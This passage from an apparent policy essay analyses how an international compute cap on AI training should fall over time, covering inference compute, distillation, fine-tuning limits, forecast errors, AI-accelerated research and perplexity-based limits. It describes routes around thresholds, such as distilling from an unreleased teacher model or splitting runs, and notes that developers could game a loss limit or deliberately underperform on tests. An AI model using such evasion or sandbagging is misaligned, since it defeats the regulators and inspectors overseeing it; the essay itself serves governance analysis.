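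Longer reasoning at the time of use needs a separate rule because it is not training. A developer can let a model think for longer, or sample many attempts, and get results that would otherwise require a larger training run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than the most efficient balance between training and use usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On the first estimate, a model trained at MIRI's cap could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP if someone paid for the extra reasoning.

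Offsetting this through the cap would require an immediate cut from 10^24 to 10^22, a reduction the formula spreads over 4.2 years at g = 3. That would restrict every developer because of what a few heavy users might do. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues instead for rules on use alongside training thresholds, which would remain as a first screen. Such rules are hard to check because, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would need to know about every copy of a model in operation. Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of reasoning take a great deal of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes that harder tasks demand more compute per answer, but also that the cost of any fixed capability falls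 fast. The protection Barnett describes therefore weakens over time, and a limit on use would have to fall as well.

Training on another model's outputs also needs its own rule. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in this and similar ways can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold, and they want regulators to allow for this when they calculate a new model's compute. Applying the full adjustment to MIRI's cap would limit a developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs to 10^23 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a company could get around a threshold that doesn't account for distillation, by training a teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and distilling it into a product below the threshold. A ban would make new teachers of that size illegal, but Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and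 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The alternative is to lower the cap for everyone at the catch-up rate. At the highest estimate of that rate, the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over a year, and developers who don't use a teacher would suffer most.

A developer can also modify an existing model. MIRI's draft limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, since it can't stop people using models whose weights are already public. That is 2 percent of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, and 0.1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant 2 percent or so once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute, and recommended counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 percent. MIRI's limit is much stricter, and needs to be,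 because the 15 percent rule concerns general ability, and fine-tuning can strongly improve narrow skills such as mathematics with less than 10 percent of the original compute.

The limit on modification has to fall as well, because better methods achieve more with the same 10^23 FLOP. It starts at a tenth of the main cap, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in half the time, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6. It also has to cover the total compute of all later training of a model, or a developer could split the work into runs that each stay just under the limit. The European Union's AI Act already counts cumulative compute. Adding up the operations isn't quite enough when a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting afresh, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Inspectors would have to count such a model at between 1.25 and about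 4 times its actual total.

### Freezing, staying below a danger level, or slowing down

The right path for the cap also depends on what the parties want it to achieve. If they want to freeze capability at today's level, the formula applies unchanged, but choosing C(0) is difficult. It should be the compute that the best current methods need to match the best current models. The size of the largest past run would be too high. Kaplan disclosed that some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer who spent 10^26 FLOP with the same methods would probably surpass them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* suggests that a freeze might suit someone worried about job losses, since even marginal improvements on current models could have large effects.

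MIRI's own aim is to stay below D, the effective compute at which AI becomes unacceptably dangerous, measured with the methods of the reference date. If the cap starts at D/m, where m is a safety margin, it could stay fixed for ln m / ln g years before lawful training became dangerous. For example, if D is 10^26 and the cap is 10^24, m is 100, and the fixed cap would be safe for 4.2 years if g is 3 or 2.6 years if g is 6. But nobody knows D, so nobody can tell how much of the margin remains. A cap that falls by a factor of g each year preserves whatever margin there was at the start. This aim therefore requires the cap to fall at the same rate as a freeze would, and the margin determines how low the cap starts.

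Parties who only want to slow progress can let the cap fall less steeply. If they are willing to let effective compute grow by a factor r each year, the rule becomes

C(t) = C(0) × (r/g)^t

Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. If g is 3, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year without a cap. A fixed cap would reduce that to threefold, and a cap that halved every year would reduce it to 1.5-fold. A fixed cap would therefore not stop the growth of effective compute, but it may be quite adequate for slowing it.

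Regulators who only want to track the most advanced models might even raise their threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European reporting threshold for general-purpose models from 10^25 to 10^26. This may be consistent with a falling cap, since a reporting threshold and a ban can have different purposes.

### How errors in g build up

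Suppose the parties assume that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and lower the cap to match, but it actually grows by a factor of g. After t years, the cap permits (g/a)^t times as much effective compute as they intended. If they assume a factor of 3 and the actual factor is 6, the cap permits twice the intended amount after one year, 8 times after three and 32 times after five. If the actual factor is 10, it permits 37 times the intended amount after three years and over 400 times after five. A cap designed for a factor of 10 would be too strict if the actual factor were only 3, permitting 1/37 of the intended amount after three years.

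Even a careful estimate of g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, can leave the cap far too high or too low. Ho's 80 percent interval for g runs from 2 to 50, so the low and high estimates of the total gain differ by a factor of 25 after one year and more than 15,000 after three. Most of the error comes from getting the rate consistently wrong, because that error's effect on the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to time. Good and bad years partly cancel out if they are independent, so their effect grows only with the square root of time.

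The required rate can also change during an agreement. Cotra and colleagues, for example, measured a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. If gw is right that this was mostly a backlog of research arriving at once, the right response would have been to make one large cut to the cap and then return to the old rate of reduction. If research has permanently sped up, the cap has to keep falling faster. The parties would have to choose between these responses before they knew which explanation was correct.

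A single invention can have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and worry that such a jump could come with little warning. A cap that fell by a factor of three each year would take almost 22 months to offset that reduction, even if all other progress stopped.

One way to size a margin is to combine these risks. Let J be the largest sudden jump the parties want to survive, h the highest value of g they want to guard against, a the rate they assume, and T the number of years before they can next revise the cap. The cap should then start lower by a factor of

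M = J × (h/a)^T

With J = 7.2, h = 10, a = 6 and a revision after one year, M is 12. A cap that the parties would otherwise have set at 10^24 FLOP would start at about 8 × 10^22. If they had to wait three years to revise it, M would be 33 and the cap would start at 3 × 10^22. Guarding against a g of 50 would require a margin of 60 for one year and over 4,000 for three. Margins are therefore practical only if the parties can revise the cap often. MIRI's 10^24 already includes some allowance for algorithmic progress, though MIRI does not calculate it this way, so applying all of M to that number would count part of the risk twice.

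### Cutting too slowly or too fast

If the cap falls too slowly, someone may lawfully train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap later will not remove it. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, along with numerous saved checkpoints, and that a state cannot reliably prove to others that it has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so states would then have to police what people do with small clusters, which is much harder than policing large training runs. If the model could automate AI research, it might also raise g.

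If the cap falls too fast, it blocks new models that would have been safe and useful. MIRI's draft limits this loss by letting people keep using older models and by allowing exceptions above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The parties can also raise a cap that proves too strict, though this might be politically difficult under an agreement designed to lower caps over time. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will still consider the loss too great.

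Cutting the cap as fast as possible also has drawbacks. Ansari cites research by Puri which found that models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks, but that crudely tightening the thresholds to catch them would disrupt much legitimate academic and business work. A steep fall also brings the cap sooner to a level that inspectors may be unable to enforce. While the cap is well above that level, there is good reason to err towards cutting too fast, because that mistake is easier to reverse than cutting too slowly, and to use exceptions to reduce the disruption.

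### Between signing and entry into force

Algorithmic progress weakens an agreed cap even before it takes effect. If the cap enters into force d years after the parties settle on a number, it is g^d times too high on its first day. A two-year delay makes it 9 times too high at g = 3, 36 times at g = 6 and 100 times at g = 10. MIRI allowed for one to two years, but arms control can take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. A three-year delay would make the cap 27 times too high at g = 3 and 216 times at g = 6.

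MIRI's draft then gives states another 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors can't properly check compliance until the move is finished. Over those 120 days, efficiency improves by a further factor of 1.4 at g = 3, or 2.1 at g = 10.

The delay begins when someone calculates the cap, which may be long before anyone signs an agreement. MIRI published its figure of 10^24 in November 2025. An equally strict cap in December 2026 would be about 3 × 10^23 if g is 3, and about 8 × 10^22 if g is 10.

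Negotiators could deal with this by writing the formula into the agreement and counting t from the date of the evidence. If entry into force took two years, the cap for g = 3 would start at 1.1 × 10^23 without renegotiation. If the agreement stated only a number, negotiators would have to guess how long ratification would take in each country.

A lower starting cap would not affect models trained before the agreement takes effect. MIRI's draft classes these as existing models, which people may keep using and may modify within the separate limit. Companies would therefore have good reason to finish their largest runs before that date, and could then use each of those models as a starting point or a teacher for later ones. To prevent this, the parties would have to apply the cap provisionally from the day they signed.

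## Would a cap slow the progress it is meant to offset?

All the estimates of g come from years when nobody limited training. Under a cap, researchers might find improvements more slowly, since they need computing power to test ideas and some ideas only help in large training runs. The cap could then fall more slowly than the formula requires. But AI systems now do part of the research, and a cap on training would not stop existing systems from continuing it.

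### What past innovations cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how many past improvements researchers could have developed under a cap. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and three earlier models those two had built on. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used, ranging from the Transformer to ways of dividing a training run among many chips.

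For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' hardware where that information was available. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap, on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways to carry out the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware, in one case with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

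Counting up Barnett's estimates gives the following totals.

| Limit on the compute for all of a paper's experiments | Innovations within the limit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 |

Barnett notes that even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The paper therefore concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. MIRI's draft combines a cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

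MIRI's cap on its own would have ruled out none of the 36 innovations. The cap is even looser than the last row suggests, because it applies to each training run, while Barnett's totals cover all the runs in a paper. Two-thirds of the innovations each took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and MIRI's draft requires no approval below that level.

But newer innovations need more compute. Excluding those that used a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The price performance of hardware improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps near that level could begin to slow progress. A falling cap would reach that point sooner. If the cap falls threefold a year while the compute needed for research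 grows 2.5-fold, the ratio of the cap to the compute needed shrinks by a factor of about 7.5 each year. But the trend comes from researchers whose budgets were growing and who had little reason to economise.

A catalogue of past successes leaves out most of the compute that research uses. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and confirming later that a method works in large models may take far more compute than the original experiments did. Barnett also had to leave out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything in post-training. These omissions make a cap look less restrictive than it would be. But researchers under a cap could run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas earlier, so many innovations might have needed less compute than their inventors used.

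The count also gives all 36 innovations equal weight. The Transformer counts as much as a small change to how a network rescales its internal values, so losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress. Developers picked these methods from a much larger set of published ideas, partly by trying them in large models. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented the Transformer, but they couldn't have tested how well it worked at 10^25 FLOP.

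### Methods that need large training runs

*Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes the Transformer and mixture of experts as breakthroughs that help only at large scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this for the Transformer. If many methods are like this, a low cap slows progress because researchers can't run the experiments that would reveal such methods, and developers get little benefit from the ones already known.

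In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.8 at 10^22. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP then matches an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^25, while one limited to 10^22 matches an ordinary model trained with 1.8 × 10^22. Cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts effective compute by a factor of almost 2,200.

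Each cut in the cap also shrinks the advantage of known methods that work better at larger scale, so effective compute falls by slightly more than the cap does. Suppose that advantage grows in proportion to F^β, where F is training compute. Effective compute then grows as F^(1+β). If algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year, the cap only has to fall by a factor of g^(1/(1+β)) each year to hold capability steady. Davidson's numbers imply a β of 0.11, so at g = 3 the cap would need to fall 2.7-fold a year instead of threefold. With three such methods in use together, it would need to fall 2.3-fold.

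The gains from new methods may also be smaller under a cap. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, it might have matched what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. A fixed cap keeps training compute constant, so 2.5 would be the relevant rate, and under a falling cap the rate would be lower still.

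Davidson expects the slowdown in algorithmic progress to be small, but was asking whether AI could keep improving itself on a constant amount of compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would immediately reduce a 10^26 FLOP training run by a factor of 100, so the slowdown could be considerably larger.

Researchers would also adapt to a cap. Barnett expects strong caps to push them towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small models. Better data is a likely example, since Patel and Han got large gains from it in very small training runs. The share of past progress that depends on scale partly reflects where well-funded companies chose to look for improvements, so it probably overstates how far g would fall under a cap.

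### AI systems as researchers

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

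METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios of 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

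Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability grows through both better methods and larger training runs. If only the methods have sped up, g must therefore reflect a speed-up of more than two times for overall progress to double its pace. Suppose methods and training runs each used to multiply effective compute by 3 every year, or by 9 together. Doubling that pace means multiplying it by 9^2, or 81, every year. If training runs still contribute a factor of 3, methods must contribute 27. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that methods are improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which would raise a g of 3 to between 16 and 27. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic gives a g of about 7.

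Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid disclosing information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen direct evidence about a leading company's g, the number that parties to a falling cap would most want, but could not publish it. Access to that evidence wouldn't have settled the value of g either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

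### Did reinforcement learning cause the change?

nostalgebraist doubts that AI researchers explain the acceleration, since OpenAI's similar change of pace in 2024 came before coding agents were good enough to take the credit. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of that one, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. On this view, Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later.

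Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR had access to figures for the compute used in each stage of training, so it may have been able to rule this explanation out. However, its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

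Others have looked for a single jump in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. That explanation is untenable because the unreleased models in METR's data continue the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Neither point is evidence against nostalgebraist's expectation of a lasting change in slope.

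It is also unclear how well benchmark scores measure usefulness in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success inside OpenAI and Google to the length that benchmark scores predict. The prediction is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Progress could still be accelerating, but these gaps are a reason to doubt that a doubling on an index means a doubling in everything that matters.

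The cause of the change affects what would happen under a cap. If the cause is reinforcement learning, g is higher than it was but need not keep rising. Developers would also have limited room to expand reinforcement learning, because it counts towards the cap in MIRI's draft. If the cause is AI assistance, g depends on how good the available AIs are at research and how many copies companies can run.

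### What a cap does to AI researchers

MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models, so Anthropic and its rivals would keep the AI models they were using for research when a cap took effect. They could even run more copies, on chips they no longer needed for their largest training runs.

The cap would stop those researchers from improving, at least for a while. If it started at 10^24 FLOP, lawful training could not match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP until methods had become a hundred times more efficient. With a fixed cap, that would take 4.2 years if g is 3 and 1.4 years if g is 27. If the cap fell as fast as methods improved, lawful training would never match that model.

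Cotra's reasoning suggests this matters a great deal. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Without faster growth in compute, a faster pace can last only if research labour grows faster. Companies can't hire people quickly enough, so AI's help has to keep increasing. Cotra guesses that this help already amounts to a tenfold increase in labour. If a cap held it at that level, g would gradually fall back.

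Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a related result with a formal model. AI progress can speed up research through greater capability, which lets AI do more kinds of research task, or through greater efficiency, which lets it produce more on its existing tasks with the same chips. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. A cap that held capability steady would therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration in this model, even if efficiency kept improving. Without such a cap, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty.

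### When g would fall, hold or rise

A simple model that Cotra uses gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. This pace is the logarithm of g in the formulas for the cap.

On these assumptions, g would fall sharply if the agreement restricted all research compute as well as the size of each training run. A tenfold cut in research compute would reduce the pace to about a third, turning a g of 6 into 1.8 and a g of 27 into 2.8. That would roughly cancel the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra attributes to AI. But the model may understate how much compute matters. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic's acceleration rules out only the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster.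 Compute might still limit progress to several times today's pace. A ban on efficiency research would lower g further if inspectors could enforce it.

A cap on run size alone would probably leave g close to its current level at first. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted under MIRI's cap, and companies would keep their chips and their AI researchers. Losing methods that need large runs would lower g, while more compute for experiments would raise it. If companies doubled their compute for experiments by moving chips from large training runs, the model implies that a g of 6 would rise to about 13. If the cap does stop capability from growing, g should decline over several years, because improvements would become harder to find and AI researchers would get no better.

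g would rise if the cap were too loose to stop that growth. If the parties lowered it threefold a year while methods improved tenfold, the effective compute available to lawful developers would grow 3.3-fold a year. Once their models overtook the existing ones, they would speed up research, and the cap would fall behind faster than a constant g implies.

The parties therefore can't assume, when they choose the first cuts, that the cap will slow algorithmic progress. It would be safer to base those cuts on the rate of progress at the time of signing, including any acceleration from AI, and to make smaller cuts only after measurements show that g has fallen.

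## Can the limit be set in effective compute instead of raw operations?

A schedule of cuts relies on a forecast of g, which may be badly wrong. The parties could avoid the forecast by capping effective compute instead of raw operations. A developer whose methods were four times as efficient as the reference methods could then use only a quarter as many operations. After a breakthrough like the Transformer, nobody would have to renegotiate the cap, because the allowance of operations would shrink immediately for developers who used the new method. But someone would have to measure the efficiency of every new method, ideally before the training run that uses it.

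### Calculating effective compute

Researchers compare two training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues define as the number m such that the new method needs only C/m operations to match what the old method achieves with C. To use this in an agreement, the parties would pick a fixed test and a reference method, such as the best published recipe on the day they sign. They would train models of several sizes with the reference method and fit a curve relating test score to compute. When a developer trained a model with a newer method, inspectors would give it the same test and read off the curve how much compute the reference method would have needed to do as well.

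Suppose the test is loss on a fixed body of text, and reference runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP reach losses of 3.49, 3.16 and 2.90. The following curve fits them:

L = 1.9 + (10^22 / F)^0.1

The 1.9, the part of the loss that training can't remove, matches the value Gundlach and colleagues used in their experiments, and the exponent is close to theirs. In this example, a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a new recipe and reaches a loss of 2.60. Setting L to 2.60 and solving for F shows that the reference recipe would need 10^22 / 0.7^10, or 3.5 × 10^23, FLOP to reach the same loss. The new recipe is therefore 3.5 times as efficient. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, the developer could use 2.8 × 10^23 raw operations, provided the recipe stayed 3.5 times as efficient in the larger run.

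If inspectors misread the loss by only 0.01, the calculated effective compute changes by about 15 percent. The choice of floor also matters. A floor of 1.8 fits the three reference runs almost as well as 1.9, but it would change the multiplier to 3.1. These errors are tolerable compared with the uncertainty in g. The parties could reduce them by training a model with the reference method all the way up to the limit, which would cost about a million dollars at MIRI's cap.

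On the reference curve, 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a loss of 2.53, so a model exceeds a limit of 10^24 FLOP if its loss is lower than 2.53, whatever method the developer used. When the test is loss, a limit on effective compute is therefore a limit on loss expressed in different units. Converting it to operations is still useful because it lets a developer estimate in advance how large a run may be.

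The choice of reference method heavily affects measured rates of progress, but under a fixed limit it changes only the number of FLOP written in the agreement, not the loss at which training has to stop. The choice does matter if the parties let effective compute grow by some factor each year, because doubling the compute of an old design such as the LSTM improves it less than doubling the compute of a Transformer.

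### The companies' old triggers

AI companies have already used effective compute in their safety policies, though only to decide when to test a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new risk evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last one, or if six months had passed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had promised only to check these conditions "routinely", and argued for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment every six months.

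Without a cap, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year at g = 3. It would quadruple every 6.7 months, so Anthropic's two conditions would have come due at about the same time.

Both companies have since dropped these triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead listed occasions for an assessment, such as the planned release of a new frontier model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February, replaced the two assessments with Risk Reports, and version 3.4, in force from July, kept that structure. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the policy, Anthropic must now publish a discussion of the risks when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same notes, records that Anthropic began using a capability index in these evaluations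 with Claude Mythos Preview.

The old triggers are weak evidence that effective compute would work as a legal limit. Each company calculated its own multiplier and didn't have to convince rivals that it was right. If the multiplier was wrong by a factor of two, the company tested a model a few months early or late, but under a cap the same error would determine whether a training run was legal.

### Why the multiplier is hard to pin down

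The multiplier can change with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss, was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. An inspector who had measured this advantage in small runs would have underestimated the effective compute of a large run by a factor of almost ten. The team also thinks some algorithms may perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Small tests would make such an algorithm look harmless. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency measurements at several scales among the data researchers most need, because current estimates assume the gains are the same at every scale.

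Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring the multiplier after the full training run, but by then the model that the cap is supposed to prevent would already exist.

The multiplier also depends on the test. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks where their single capability score predicted models' results badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Anthropic's methods would therefore get a higher multiplier, and a smaller allowance of raw operations, if the test were coding than if it were GeoBench. Each government would have a reason to favour tests on which its own companies do badly.

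A combined index reduces this problem but is awkward to write into a treaty. Its scale is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, as the zero point. When they add benchmarks or models and refit the formula, the scores of old models can change. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. The parties could freeze a version of the index, but models would soon approach full marks on its benchmarks.

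Reinforcement learning is even harder to convert into effective compute, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. Each pretraining step reveals which of 50,000 to 100,000 possible pieces of text comes next, which *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts at no more than about 16 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of such pieces before it gets a reward, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. But that bit may concern exactly the skill that a developer wants or a benchmark measures, so counting bits doesn't provide a conversion rate either.

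The remaining option is to measure an improvement by how much extra pretraining would have raised a model's benchmark scores by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models use much more compute per answer. Such a figure is an average over particular models and tests, so it could not settle a dispute over a single training run.

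All of these measurements require access to the developer's work. To estimate a multiplier before a large run, inspectors would have to train small models with the developer's code and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. States would also have a reason to understate how efficient their methods were, since a lower multiplier would allow them more operations.

### Pachocki's limit on loss

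Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to argue for using perplexity in shared safety standards. Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, AI developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, which is the current practice.

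Pachocki named no figure for the first limit, but expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange between the two companies, reports a log-perplexity of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. At the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 within two and a half months and 0.68 within four, so a limit set in that range would soon constrain OpenAI.

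Unlike a limit on raw operations, a limit on loss doesn't weaken as pretraining improves, because more efficient methods lower the loss. Loss also summarises a broad range of abilities, and models don't reach a perfect score on it as they do on most benchmarks. Developers can measure it during pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that may make a model more dangerous, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seemed to account for much of the recent acceleration.

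Where to put the limit is much less clear. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki extrapolates his range from recent progress and admits to not knowing what the new capabilities will be. MIRI's cap on operations has the same weakness, so this uncertainty is no reason to prefer either kind of limit.

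Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit on loss per token. Suppose one model divides a thousand characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides them into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, and a limit on loss per character would affect them equally. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard. The parties would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

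### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and, according to 机器之心, considers it a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, as the figures in 机器之心's account show. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the results can only be meaningfully compared within each company. The index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

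| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models would have counted as equal.

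The rise among the Sonnet models also appears outside Anthropic's index. Using their own collection of benchmark results, Ho and colleagues scored the same three models at 1.81, 1.97 and 2.22. On their scale, the rise of 0.41 from the first to the last is worth exp(0.41/0.168), or about 11 times as much training compute. The constant 0.168 is an average, and replacing it with the value from a single LLaMA family gives anywhere from about 7 to about 60 times. Measured by loss, the gain in effective compute is zero. No inspector could defend a precise multiplier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because these estimates differ so widely and because some of the improvement came from letting the model reason at length during the tests, which isn't training.

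Ivanov found that open models with equal loss still improved about half as fast as the open frontier. If closed models behave the same way, a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It may slow progress by less than that, because the developers of those models faced no limit. If they had, they would probably have put more of their compute and researchers into reinforcement learning.

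Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of their data diverge from the test's. The finished product could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and no customer pays for low pretraining loss. To do badly on a capability index, a company would have to ship a worse product or deliberately underperform in the tests, which auditors have a better chance of catching. Davidmanheim disagrees in part, and thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, though easy enough for someone set on sabotaging it. Kaplan's argument is stronger when the metric is used to set a limit, because most experience of gaming comes from companies trying to raise their scores, whereas a limit rewards companies for lowering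 their scores.

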